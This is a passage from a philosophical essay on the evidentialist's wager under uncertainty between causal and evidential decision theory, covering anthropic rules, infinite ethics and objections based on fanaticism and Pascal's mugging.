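Only the evidentialist who follows SIA accepts both bets, and she loses $2 however the coin lands. DiGiovanni takes this example from Briggs, who also proved that the other two combinations are safe from Dutch books in problems of this kind. Each of those two combinations counts the awakenings once, either in the probabilities or in the payoffs.

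An evidentialist might therefore drop SIA, but Conitzer shows that this isn't always enough. In his variant, Beauty wakes on both days. One coin makes Monday's room white or black, and another makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. In a white room, three histories are equally likely, and in two of them the second coin landed "opposite", so her credence in that result is two thirds whichever anthropic rule she prefers. She can take a bet that wins 9 on "opposite" and loses 24 on "grey", which has an expected value of −2. But she expects to do the same in the black room, so EDT counts a gain of 18 instead of 9, and the expected value becomes +4. If she has also accepted an earlier bet that wins 22 on "grey" and loses 20 on "opposite", she is certain to lose 2.

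The white and black awakenings are alike but distinguishable, as are most of the correlated agents in the wager. Conitzer also gives a version with two women who bet from a joint account. This version is even closer to the altruist's position, but he is less sure that a guaranteed loss shared between two agents shows that either is irrational.

DiGiovanni doesn't think double counting is an error, because the probability of a world and the number of agents in it who decide as one does are different facts, and a good decision should take account of both. If Beauty could bind herself on Sunday, she would refuse to take both bets. Otherwise, by the time she wakes she can no longer change the Sunday bet, so only the remaining choice matters. He adds that it would be odd for someone's beliefs about the world to depend on which decision theory she accepts, or on whether she is altruistic. This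 point is especially strong for a hedger. If she has 99% credence in CDT and 1% in EDT, avoiding every double count would mean using SIA for one theory's calculation and not for the other's. The theories would then differ in more than how they suppose that an act is performed.

Refusing to update can also lead an agent to undercount the effects on other people. DiGiovanni describes ten people and a coin toss. On heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Each person with a jacket can take a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. If everyone accepts, the group loses $2.50 on average. Suppose an altruistic evidentialist finds that she has a jacket, and that her accepting makes each of the others only ten percentage points more likely to accept. If she doesn't update, she weighs a loss of $1.90 on tails against a gain of $5 on heads, and accepts.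 If she updates using SIA, tails is ten times as likely as heads, so she refuses. Where correlations are weak, as the wager assumes, ignoring the anthropic evidence can therefore be the greater mistake.

Armstrong (2011) tries to avoid choosing between rules. He argues that a few principles settle the variants of Sleeping Beauty once the decision problem is fully specified. For agents who aren't identical, he proposes an "anthropic decision theory" based on beliefs about how their decisions are linked. He recommends it for its practical gains, without claiming it is the ideal theory.

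Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, prefers SIA to SSA. He thinks we should consider accepting SIA's best-known awkward result, the Presumptuous Philosopher, who is almost certain, before anyone has tested it, of whichever theory of the cosmos has the most observers. He also warns that both rules cast doubt on the idea that humanity is living very early in the history of a vast civilisation, which is where the finite version of the wager gets its numbers. Suppose about 120 billion people have lived so far, and that 30 billion or 10¹⁶ more are equally likely to follow. Being among the first 120 billion would be very unlikely if the larger future were real, so SSA reduces that future's probability to about 1 in 67,000. The expected number of future people falls from 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 180 billion, which is still more than the 30 billion with which the wager could already succeed.

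The anthropic rules matter more for the sign of the stakes than for their size. The altruist in the earlier example thought it equally likely that 60% of the twins are good or that 60% are evil. If she updates on her own values using SIA or the broad form of SSA, the probability that most twins are good rises to 60%, and the multiplier rises from 1 to 401. If she uses the minimal form of SSA, nothing changes, because both worlds contain agents like her. An evidentialist who avoids double counting by not updating therefore can't use her own existence as evidence that most twins are good, and must rely on evolution and on the link between values and reasoning.

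## Adding up stakes in an infinite universe

If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many correlated agents, including exact copies of the altruist who face the same choice. This seems to help the wager, because the number of correlated agents would then exceed any finite threshold. But ordinary addition can't compare infinite totals, and without another way to compare them, EDT may make no recommendation in Moral Newcomb.

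### How likely an infinite universe is

An infinite universe contains infinitely many copies of her if matter is spread throughout it roughly as it is in our part, and every large enough volume has at least some fixed chance of producing someone like her. Even a tiny chance is enough, because there are infinitely many such volumes.

Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, reviews the evidence that space is infinite. In standard cosmology, zero or negative curvature suggests an infinite universe, and data from the WMAP and Planck missions strongly suggest that the part we can observe has zero curvature. A flat space can still be finite if it wraps around, like a video game in which a player who exits on the right reappears on the left. The 2013 Planck results did not support this idea, but Askell calls it an open question. Measurements are also never exact, so space could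 curve very slightly and close up far beyond what we can see.

A second reason comes from inflation, the theory that the universe expanded exponentially for a brief time just after the Big Bang. Alan Guth proposed it partly to explain why opposite sides of the sky look so alike even though light has not had time to travel between them. In later versions, expansion stops in some pockets and continues outside them, which can produce infinitely many "pocket universes", each infinite in extent.

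Wilkinson thinks a rational person should give quite a high credence, perhaps above 50%, to at least one of the theories that imply infinitely many such agents. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, is more guarded. He describes cosmology as in flux and its conclusions as tentative, but thinks it would be unreasonable to assume a finite universe. Nobody can observe the copies, so the case for them will always depend on extending theories well beyond their supporting evidence. Still, an infinite universe is a serious possibility, which may be enough for the wager.

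### When every total is the same infinity

Suppose all the correlated agents are perfect copies of the altruist and the predictors never make mistakes. If she takes one box, infinitely many copies save ten people each, and if she takes both, they save one each.

By the usual standard for infinite sets, the copies save the same number of people whether they all one-box or all two-box. We can number the copies and pair the ten people copy 1 saves by one-boxing with the ten that copies 1 to 10 save by two-boxing, the ten copy 2 saves with the ten that copies 11 to 20 save, and so on. Everyone on both sides has a partner, so the totals are equal, and EDT seems to be indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing.

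CDT faces a similar problem, because an infinite total stays the same when one life is added to it. Bostrom calls this *infinitarian paralysis*. If value is the sum of everything good and bad in the universe, and that sum is infinite, then causing a genocide and preventing one seem equally good. With infinite amounts of both good and bad, the sum is undefined. Tarsney and Wilkinson observe in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined.

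Unlike an evidentialist, a causalist can avoid this problem by evaluating only the changes that her act would cause and ignoring the rest of the universe. Two-boxing still saves one more life on this approach. This would reverse the wager. If EDT is indifferent and CDT favours two-boxing by one life, the altruist is in the same position as in Almost Equal Amounts, and she should take both boxes even if she is nearly certain of EDT.

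Bostrom doubts that this solution works. It implies that she ought to do good even when the world as a whole gets no better. It also relies on physics that might be wrong. If she gives any positive probability to theories on which her act could affect infinitely many people, the expected value of its effects is undefined again.

One could also compare universes by their average value per unit of volume, which Bostrom calls *value-density*. The altruist can't change the density of an infinite universe by herself, but her choice can be evidence about infinitely many other agents. If each unit of volume contains one correlated agent with δ = 0.01, EDT's stakes are 0.088 lives per unit of volume and CDT's are zero. The wager then favors EDT at any positive credence in it, but only because the one life at stake under CDT doesn't affect the density. Bostrom also objects that anyone who cares about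 the total amount of good should think a large happy world better than a small one of the same density.

So the method of adding up can remove either theory's stakes. A fair comparison needs a method that gives weight to both a single life and an infinite number of lives.

### Comparing worlds one region at a time

Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a suitable method in 1997. MacAskill and colleagues use a simplified version, which they call *Catching Up*. They compare how much value two worlds contain within a region around the altruist, and repeat the comparison as the region grows without limit. If one world has more value in every region beyond a certain size, it is the better world.

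The next table applies this to a universe that also contains anti-correlated agents. For simplicity, all correlations and predictions are perfect, so an agent who takes one box saves ten people and an agent who takes both saves one.

| Region | Correlated agents, including the altruist | Anti-correlated agents | Lives saved if she takes one box | Lives saved if she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
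| 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 21 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 33 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 106 | 70 |
| 4 | 30 | 15 | 315 | 180 |

If correlated agents stay in the majority in all larger regions, the one-boxing world is better, even though it is worse in the first region. The method also restores CDT's stakes, because when nothing else differs, one extra life puts a world ahead by one in every region that includes the person saved.

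Catching Up ranks worlds without measuring how much better one is than another. Bostrom objects to all such rankings because an agent who is unsure what her act will lead to can't use them to weigh its possible outcomes by their probabilities. A hedger has the same problem, since she has to compare the sizes of the two theories' stakes. To fix this, Frank Arntzenius suggested in 2014 that we compare the *expected* value of two acts in each region. On *Expected Catching Up*, an act is better if its expected value is higher in every region beyond a certain size.

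A hedger can apply this rule to meta expected value. If all the correlated agents share the altruist's values, δ = 0.01, and predictors are right 99% of the time, the earlier formula for a finite world gives the stakes within each region.

| Other correlated agents in the region | EDT's stakes | CDT's stakes | Credence in EDT needed to one-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.6 lives | 1 life | 5.4% |
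| 10,000 | 888.8 lives | 1 life | 0.11% |
| 1,000,000 | 88,008.8 lives | 1 life | 0.0011% |

The last column falls towards zero as the region grows. For any credence above zero, there is some region beyond which one-boxing always has the higher meta expected value, so the altruist should take one box. At a credence of one in a million, this happens once the region contains about 11.4 million other agents. (Whether such a result discredits the argument is a question about tiny credences in general.)

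The result doesn't depend on the exact hedging rule. Even if an agent follows the less credible theory only when its stakes are a thousand or a billion times as high, some region will meet that condition. The exchange rate between the theories doesn't matter either. If a life weighed 1,000 times as much under CDT as under EDT, an agent with 1% credence in EDT would need 1,124,900 other agents instead of 1,025, but an infinite universe has enough in either case. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that they don't need their argument for a shared value function in the infinite case.

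However, the exchange rate must stay fixed as the regions grow. Equalising the two theories' variance separately in each region would cancel the growth in the evidential stakes, as it did in the finite case.

She also doesn't need to be sure that the universe is infinite. If she thinks this is only 10% likely, the expected number of agents in each region is at least a tenth of what it would be if she were certain, and it still grows without limit.

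### What the growing regions leave open

Each row of the table is ordinary arithmetic, but the conclusion about the whole universe needs a further principle. In Wilkinson's example of how such an inference can fail, a square with one-metre sides repeatedly doubles in width and halves in height. Its area is one square metre after any finite number of steps, but if the process could be completed, the result would be an infinitely long line, whose area would be zero or undefined. So a fact about every finite stage may not hold at infinity, and Expected Catching Up needs a defence as a principle about value.

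Expected Catching Up also has odd consequences, such as recommending a gamble that is certain to make things worse. One such gamble involves an endless row of towns. With probability 1/2 it saves four people in the first town and kills five in the second. With probability 1/4 it saves eight in the second and kills nine in the third. With probability 1/8 it saves sixteen in the third and kills seventeen in the fourth, and so on. Whatever happens, the gamble kills one more person than it saves. But the expected net number of lives saved is 2 in the first town, 1.5 in the first two towns together and 1.25 in the first three, and it never falls below 1 however many towns are included, so the principle recommends taking the gamble.

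Moral Newcomb doesn't have this structure, because each agent's stakes are the same however far away she is. The example therefore gives us more reason to doubt that Expected Catching Up is correct in general than to doubt what it implies about the boxes.

MacAskill and colleagues also mention Bostrom's proposal to measure infinite worlds with *hyperreal numbers*, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers and obey the usual rules for adding and multiplying. Bostrom represents a world by its running totals as the region grows. If each step adds one copy of the altruist, and each copy saves one person, the totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which define an infinite number ω. If each copy saves ten people, the totals are 10, 20, 30 and so on, which define 10ω. The difference, 9ω, remains infinite when multiplied by any ordinary positive credence. A single extra life adds exactly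 1, so the method also counts what is at stake under CDT.

The running totals have to define the number. If the local values themselves (1, 1, 1 and so on) defined it, changing one of them would not change the number, because sequences that differ in only finitely many places define the same hyperreal number.

The drawback is that some comparisons depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice. Suppose one world contains nothing of value, while in another the local values are 1, −2, 1, repeated forever. The second world's running totals are 1, −1, 0, repeated forever. To compare it with the empty world, one must decide which infinite sets of places count as "almost all" of them. The second world is better, worse or equally good depending on that decision, and ethics seems to offer no reason to decide one way rather than another. The wager avoids this problem if correlated agents clearly predominate,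 because one option's running total then stays higher than the other's.

### Moving the same people around

A more serious objection is that the results of these methods depend on where people are. The *Pareto principle* applies to worlds that contain exactly the same people. If everyone is at least as well off in one world as in another, the first is at least as good, and if someone is also better off, the first is better. Two worlds are therefore equally good if everyone is equally well off in both.

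To see the conflict, suppose each agent in the universe has one patient. If the altruist takes one box, the patients of correlated agents (C) live and the patients of anti-correlated agents (A) die. If she takes both boxes, the reverse happens. There are infinitely many patients of each kind, and the table lists them in order of distance from her.

| Order of patients | Survivors among the nearest 300 if she takes one box | Survivors if she takes both | Better choice according to Catching Up |
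|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, A, repeated forever | 200 | 100 | One box |
| A, A, C, repeated forever | 100 | 200 | Two boxes |

The second row contains the same patients as the first. Because there are infinitely many of each kind, we can rearrange them from one order to the other without leaving anyone out. For either choice, each patient has the same fate in both rows, so by Pareto the rearrangement doesn't change the value of the world. But it reverses the verdict of Expected Catching Up, a problem that MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge.

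Bostrom thinks some people could treat this as a fairly small concession. They could still hold that everyone counts equally, and add up value as usual in a finite world. But he thinks it contradicts the spirit of classical utilitarianism, which gives no weight to where people live.

Keeping Pareto has its own cost. Askell combines it with three other axioms:

- *Transitivity:* if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
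- *The permutation principle:* one can change which people occupy which positions in a pair of worlds and leave all the qualitative facts about the pair the same.
- *Qualitativeness:* if one world is at least as good as another, the same holds for any pair of worlds that duplicates their qualitative features.

From these axioms Askell derives that most infinite worlds are incomparable, which means that neither is at least as good as the other. The patients can illustrate an argument of this kind. Let A1 be one of the A patients, and consider four worlds:

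| World | C patients | A1 | Other A patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one box) | Live | Dies | Die |
| 2 (two boxes) | Die | Lives | Live |
| 3 | Die | Dies | Live |
| 4 | Live | Lives | Die |

Suppose that world 1 is at least as good as world 2. World 2 is better than world 3 by Pareto, because A1 lives and everyone else fares the same. Worlds 3 and 4 have the same pattern as worlds 1 and 2, with one infinite group living only in the first world of the pair and another living only in the second. By the permutation principle, we can arrange people so that the two pairs are qualitatively alike, so world 3 must be at least as good as world 4. But world 4 is better than world 1 by Pareto, again because of A1. By transitivity, world 1 would be better than itself. A matching argument shows that world 2 isn't at least as good as world 1 either.

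Askell argues that giving up any of the four axioms would be highly undesirable, but also that accepting so much incomparability creates serious puzzles for both consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will "probably endorse a view that supports the Wager".

The condition matters, because an altruist who accepts Askell's axioms may find that the infinite case favours CDT. Under CDT, the altruist in Moral Newcomb compares worlds that differ only in whether one more patient gets a dose, and the extra dose is better by Pareto. Under EDT, the altruist compares worlds that are each better for infinitely many people and worse for infinitely many others, so EDT gives no verdict. It gives none even if there are no anti-correlated agents, as long as the predictors sometimes make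 mistakes, because 1% of the infinitely many one-boxers find box B empty and infinitely many patients die whom two-boxing would have saved. CDT has less of an advantage in ordinary decisions, where most acts leave someone worse off and Pareto alone can't rank the results.

### Agreement from every starting point

Catching Up, as MacAskill and colleagues state it, has a further weakness, because its regions are centred on the person choosing. Imagine an endless road with one agent at every whole kilometre east and west of a milestone, and nobody at the milestone. The agents to the east are correlated with the altruist and those to the west are anti-correlated. The altruist is the third agent to the east. Any large region centred on her contains six more correlated than anti-correlated agents, so the one-boxing world counts as better. Any large region centred on the third agent to the west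 contains six more anti-correlated than correlated agents, so the two-boxing world counts as better. The worlds are the same in both comparisons, so it would be strange if the better one depended on where the regions were centred.

Wilkinson uses a stricter principle called *Expansionism*, under which one world is better only if it stays ahead in all large enough regions around *every* starting point. On the endless road, it ranks neither world above the other. Some extensions of additive ethics to infinite worlds can't compare any realistic outcomes, but Wilkinson says that all the others satisfy Expansionism. Expansionism still conflicts with Pareto. In the row C, C, A, repeated forever, the C patients are in the majority around every starting point, and moving the patients still reverses the verdict. For reasons like this, Askell rejects such principles in favour of Pareto.

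The argument for the wager also has a gap, which the road example shows. MacAskill and colleagues assume that every large enough region around the altruist contains more correlated than anti-correlated agents. This is true on the road, but the correlated agents never outnumber the anti-correlated ones by more than six, including the altruist herself. If δ is 0.01 for the other correlated agents and −0.01 for the anti-correlated ones, EDT's stakes stay at 9.24 lives however large the region is. She would need about 9.8% credence in EDT to take one box, only slightly less than if she were alone. Every non-zero credence would be enough only if the surplus of correlated agents kept growing with the region.

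Wilkinson's condition provides this by requiring correlated agents to outnumber anti-correlated ones by density, meaning that they make up a larger fraction of all the agents in a region as it expands. Counting the two groups wouldn't work, because both may be infinite. If 60% of the agents in every large region are correlated with her and 40% are anti-correlated to the same degree, the surplus of correlated agents is a fifth of the region's population. At 1% credence in EDT, one-boxing wins once the region contains more than 5,125 other agents.

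The earlier arguments about the balance of twins also apply here, but the stakes now grow without limit in whichever direction the balance tips. If the balance is exactly even, Expansionism may give no answer. Wilkinson shows that when two repeated prospects have equal expected value, the difference between them behaves like a random walk that never settles on one side of zero. Expected Catching Up does give an answer, because the distant agents cancel out in expectation and leave the 8.8 lives in the altruist's own problem.

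When one prospect has the higher expected value, Wilkinson's approach can let an evidentialist choose it without calculating an expected value for the universe, which avoids the trouble with the row of towns. If the other agents' results vary independently, given her choice, the law of large numbers makes it certain that one-boxing goes with the better world. That certainty may be too much to expect, because in the earlier statistical model the fraction of agents who one-box is unknown, and her one-boxing makes a high fraction more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A hedger also still has to compare this result with the one life at stake under CDT. Wilkinson reports that his verdicts agree with those of Arntzenius's theory and a later one of his own, both of which extend expected value to infinite worlds.

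### Leaving infinite worlds out

An altruist who rejects all these methods could ignore infinite worlds and choose as if the universe were certainly finite. Bostrom calls this policy "infinity shades" and shows how it can distort ordinary decisions. Suppose a research council can fund either a group in Oxford whose theory implies an infinite universe or a group in Cambridge whose theory implies a finite one. Funding a group does more good if its theory is true, and the Oxford application is slightly stronger. A council member who ignores infinite worlds will still fund Cambridge, because she has excluded every case where the Oxford theory is true.

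In Moral Newcomb, the policy would return her to the finite thresholds, so the number of agents and the strength of their correlations would matter again. Treutlein also assumes a finite number of agents in his model of cooperation between distant agents, although he thinks that if the universe is large enough for such cooperation, it is most likely infinite. He expects that solving the problems of infinite ethics would not change his conclusions. He is more worried that there may be a continuum of agents and value systems, which could raise problems that his finite model doesn't capture.

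## Checking whether a tiny credence decides everything

In an infinite universe, any credence in EDT above zero is enough for the wager to favor EDT, because the stakes under EDT keep growing as the region considered grows. In a large finite population, a tiny credence is enough. The table applies the threshold rule to Moral Newcomb and to the harder version with nine doses in box A, assuming that all the other agents share the altruist's values and that δ is 0.01.

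| Other agents | Credence in EDT needed, one dose in box A | Credence in EDT needed, nine doses in box A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 91.8% |
| 1,025 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 million | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 890 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 880 million | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 880 trillion (about 1 in 10¹⁵) | 1 in 8.9 trillion |

So a hedger who believes there are 10¹⁶ such agents should take one box even if she thinks the odds against EDT are hundreds of trillions to one. She is then almost certain that she is giving up a life for nothing. Many people would take this result as a sign that the argument has gone wrong.

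### The resemblance to Pascal

Blaise Pascal argued that someone who doubts that God exists should still live as a believer, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, the reward is finite. As Balfour (2020) recounts in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger promises Pascal so much in return for his wallet that handing it over has the higher expected utility, even though Pascal hardly believes him. In Balfour's own version, the mugger appeals to research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. *The Evidentialist's Wager* takes its population figures from the same kind of research.

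The wager is harder to dismiss than Pascal's mugging. A mugger can name any sum he likes, so Pascal can reasonably trust him less as the promise grows. But learning that the universe contains more people gives the altruist no reason to lower her credence in EDT.

The other difference is that for many people the wager doesn't depend on a tiny credence. With nine doses in box A, an agent with 10% credence in EDT needs about 10,000 other correlated agents for the wager to favor taking one box, and one with 30% needs about 2,500. Even if an agent thinks there is only a 10% chance of a million correlated agents and otherwise none, she needs just 1.1% credence in EDT to take one box. People don't usually consider it Pascalian to act on a probability of about 1%, such as when they insure a house against fire.

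The wager can be moderate or extreme. In the moderate wager, the agent thinks EDT is less likely than CDT but takes it seriously, and the correlated agents raise the stakes under EDT enough to outweigh her lower credence in it. In the extreme wager, she thinks EDT is almost certainly false and follows it only because the population of correlated agents is so large. MacAskill and colleagues argue for both, and for the extreme wager mainly when they discuss the infinite case. The comparison with Pascal's mugging is an objection only to the extreme wager.

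### Arguments about fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines the disputed principle, fanaticism. It holds that for any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that getting V with that probability, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

Wilkinson's main example is Dyson's Wager. A donor has $2,000. She can pay for bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but there is a tiny chance that it will lead to infinitely many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that he finds this conclusion counterintuitive, but argues that rejecting Fanaticism is worse.

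One of his arguments, which he credits to Nicholas Beckstead, proceeds by small steps. Saving one life for certain seems worse than saving ten billion with a probability of 0.999999. That seems worse than a slightly lower probability of saving vastly more people, and so on. If every step is an improvement, and betterness is transitive, the last gamble is better than the first option. After about 11.4 million steps, the probability of saving anyone has fallen below 1 in 88,000, and further steps can make it as low as one likes.

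Stopping the series means accepting that at some point no increase in the number of lives, however large, can make up for losing a millionth of the remaining probability. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call theories that accept this "timid", and argue that every theory must be timid, reckless (their word for fanatical) or non-transitive. Wilkinson concedes that someone might find timidity easier to accept than Fanaticism, so he doesn't consider this argument decisive.

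He also questions the intuition against Fanaticism. In the experiments he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and some subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings are good reasons to distrust our intuitions about small probabilities. They support the moderate wager, since a person who ignores a 1% credence in EDT may be making the same mistake as the respondents who ignored a 1% risk of harm. But they don't show that the fanatical verdict is correct, because someone who is bad at judging a 1% risk may still be right to refuse odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

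Even a full defence of Fanaticism wouldn't establish the extreme wager. Wilkinson's argument is about small probabilities of outcomes, such as whether the positronium research will succeed, while the hedger has a small credence in a theory of how to choose. To apply Fanaticism to that credence, she needs a rule like meta expected value, which treats uncertainty about theories in the same way as uncertainty about facts. Someone could accept Fanaticism about outcomes and still reject that rule.

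### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to block the extreme wager is to ignore any theory whose probability is below some cut-off, such as one in a million. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon and, more recently, the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have proposed ignoring outcomes that are improbable enough. Smith argues that people have limited time and can't work out exact probabilities, so any norm for them must allow a margin of error. On his argument, the norm that they may ignore outcomes with probability zero must therefore also cover outcomes with probability close enough to zero.

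Wilkinson replies that the same reasoning applies to the new norm. If people may ignore probabilities below a margin ε, and that norm must also allow for error, then they may ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all probabilities. This reply works against the argument from tolerance, but one can also adopt a cut-off simply because the alternative seems worse.

The drawback of a cut-off is that differences in credence too small for people to measure in themselves can have enormous effects. With a cut-off of one in a million and 10¹⁶ correlated agents, an altruist whose credence in EDT is 1.01 in a million counts about 890 million distant lives in favour of taking one box, even after multiplying by that credence, but she counts none if her credence is 0.99 in a million.

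She must also decide which probability to compare with the cut-off. She could divide EDT into a hundred versions, each of which might fall below the cut-off even though EDT as a whole does not. The correlation raises a similar problem, because a δ of 1% could mean that about one in a hundred of the others will almost certainly choose differently depending on her choice, or that there is a 1% chance that all of them will and a 99% chance that none will. The expected number of lives is the same in both cases. But if her credence in EDT is also 1%, the chance that her choice is relevant to anyone else's is about 1% in the first case and about 1 in 10,000 in the second. A cut-off of 1 in 1,000 might therefore block the wager only in the second case.

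### Putting a limit on value

Another approach is to keep small probabilities but limit how much value can be at stake. Suppose saving n lives is worth K × (1 − e^(−n/K)), where K is large. The first few lives then count almost fully, later ones count for less, and no number of lives is worth more than K. If an altruist applies this to the lives at stake in Moral Newcomb under each theory, the stakes never exceed K under EDT and stay close to 1 under CDT. The credence in EDT needed for one-boxing therefore never falls much below 1 in K.

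K would have to be below about 2,000 to rule out following EDT at a credence of 1 in 2,000. With K at 1,000, saving 10,000 people is worth 99.995% as much as saving everyone who will ever live, which few altruists would accept. A higher limit is easier to believe but rules out less. With K at ten billion, a credence in EDT close to one in ten billion could still determine the choice.

Bounded value also makes the ranking of gambles depend on their scale. With K at 1,000, a 1% chance of saving 200 people is worth 1.8, which is better than saving one person for certain, worth 1. If both numbers of people are multiplied by a thousand, the ranking reverses, because a 1% chance of saving 200,000 is worth 10 and saving 1,000 for certain is worth 632. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects Fanaticism must accept either this sort of dependence on scale or an absurd sensitivity to tiny differences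 between gambles.

One could apply the limit to the total value of the world rather than to the stakes of a particular choice. But then the value of saving someone today depends on how many good lives there have already been, including lives in ancient Egypt that our choices can't affect. Philosophers call this the Egyptology Objection. *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, an online answer from a defender of Fanaticism, describes bounded value as at least a little plausible for a person's own good, but not in morality, partly because of this objection. A limit on total value may also do little against the wager, because in a world that already contains 10¹⁶ good lives, it also shrinks the value of the one life at stake under CDT.

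### Refusing to maximise across theories

The altruist could instead accept expected value within each theory but not across theories. My Favourite Theory does this, but it also rules out the moderate wager, so an agent who leans only slightly towards CDT must take the gum in High-Stakes Predictor I.

She could also maximise meta expected value but limit the advantage that high stakes can give a theory. If she treats one theory's stakes as at most 1,000 times the other's, EDT prevails only if her credence in it is above about 0.1%, however many agents there are. This keeps the moderate wager and blocks the extreme one. But she has no principled reason to choose 1,000 over 100 or 10,000. And at a credence of 0.05% in EDT, she would still take the gum, although she thinks there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that a million lives count against it.

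*Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, an online essay, argues that limits of this kind don't solve the problem, because nobody should be certain that the limits are correct. Suppose an altruist has 99% credence that value is bounded and 1% that it isn't. With 10¹⁶ correlated agents, her doubt means that the bound raises the required credence in EDT only about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 8.8 trillion.

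The essay acknowledges that readers may find this suspicious, since such views are meant to let people disregard remote possibilities. The suspicion has some basis, because the calculation assumes that one should maximise expected value across views about whether value has a limit, and someone who refuses to maximise across theories has already rejected that step. She can also be uncertain about her refusal, so she does face the regress described earlier. But the regress affects every view about hedging, and the fanatic can't simply assume that it ends in the fanatic's favour.

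### Wagers for other theories

A standard objection to Pascal's wager is that other gods are possible, including one who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. A similar objection applies to the extreme wager, because EDT isn't the only theory that can take distant agents into account.

Under the Contrary Theory, an invented rival to EDT, an agent should choose as if every distant agent will do the opposite of what she does. With a million other agents, this theory favours taking both boxes by about 8.8 million lives, while EDT favours taking one box by 88,009. If the altruist has 1% credence in EDT, a credence of about 1 in 10,000 in the Contrary Theory is enough to make her take both boxes. Adding more agents doesn't help EDT, because the stakes grow at the same rate under both theories.

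This is easy to answer in the moderate wager. Some able decision theorists accept EDT, and there are serious arguments for it. There are no arguments for the Contrary Theory, which ignores what the agent knows about how others reason, so her credence in it should be far below 1 in 10,000.

That answer fails against theories whose stakes grow faster. Suppose the Pairs Theory counts 8.8 lives in favour of two boxes for every *pair* of distant agents. A million agents form about 500 billion pairs, so if a hedger has 1% credence in EDT, a credence of one in five billion in the Pairs Theory is enough to outweigh EDT. With ten times as many agents, a tenth of that credence is enough. In an infinite universe, a hedger who compares larger and larger regions would have to follow the Pairs Theory if she gave it any credence at all.

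The extreme wager relies on the premise that it's unreasonable to give EDT a credence of exactly zero, as many causalists might. If so, it's hard to see why an evidentialist should be allowed to give zero credence to the Pairs Theory, even though nobody believes it. The extreme wager therefore leads to whichever theory has the fastest-growing stakes among those with any credence at all, which may not be EDT. To be sure of reaching EDT, a hedger has to limit the influence of tiny credences, and that leaves only the moderate wager.

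### Risk aversion when many agents choose alike

Wilkinson argues that an altruistic evidentialist can't be risk-averse in practice, even if risk aversion is rational in principle. If so, such a person can't rely on ordinary risk aversion to resist either wager.

Suppose people are drowning. A rescuer can save one person for certain, or spin a roulette wheel with 37 numbers and save 38 people if it lands on 0 and nobody otherwise. The expected number saved by the gamble is 38/37, or about 1.03, so a risk-neutral rescuer takes it. Two standard theories permit her to play safe:

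- *Expected utility theory* lets each additional life add less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the number saved, the safe option scores 1 and the gamble √38/37, or 0.17.
- *Risk-weighted expected utility theory*, from Lara Buchak, gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If the rescuer squares that chance, the gamble scores 38 × (1/37)², or 0.03.

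Now suppose many other rescuers face the same choice, each with a separate wheel, and will decide as she does. Under EDT, she must compare everyone playing safe with everyone gambling. With enough rescuers, the law of large numbers makes it almost certain that gambling will save more people in total, so even a cautious person should prefer it.

Wilkinson says that with 1,000 repetitions both rules favour the gamble, but only the square-root rule does. It gives 31.90 for the gamble and 31.62 for safety, and it begins to favour the gamble at about 360 repetitions. The other rule squares the probabilities, which amounts to scoring a gamble by the average of the *worse* of two independent tries. It gives about 917 lives for 1,000 spins, compared with 1,000 for safety, and favours the gamble only after about 16,500 spins. The error doesn't affect Wilkinson's general claim, but the number of repetitions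 needed depends heavily on the kind of caution.

For some kinds of caution, no finite number of others deciding alike is enough to make the rescuer prefer the gamble. Suppose the utility of saving v people is 1 − 2^(−v), which never reaches 1. The expected utility of the safe option falls short of 1 by 0.5, and that of the gamble by about 0.97. With this function, repeating an option n times raises its shortfall to the nth power. Since 0.5ⁿ is less than 0.97ⁿ for every n, the rescuer prefers the safe option however many others there are. Repetition also doesn't determine which option to choose when both have the same expected value.

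In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson uses exceptions like these to defend risk aversion for a person who faces many similar decisions in one lifetime. The argument against risk aversion in that case also requires resolute choice, the controversial principle that each decision should fit the best overall plan. The evidentialist's version doesn't require this principle, because a single choice is already evidence about all the others.

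The argument is stronger if there are infinitely many correlated rescuers. Then, with probability 1, the gamblers save more people in every large enough region around any starting point, so their world is better by the standard used earlier for infinite worlds. Everyone, however cautious, should prefer an option that is certain to be better, so the exception for functions like 1 − 2^(−v) no longer applies.

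She may be unsure whether there are infinitely many rescuers. Wilkinson thinks that a credence of 1% or even 0.1% is enough, because the gain is infinite if they exist and any loss is finite if they don't. This step is close to Fanaticism, and an altruist whose utility has an upper limit can reject it. He replies that an infinite universe is much more likely than that, and that refusing such a good chance of infinite gain would require an extreme attitude to risk.

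### Outcomes that depend on the same facts

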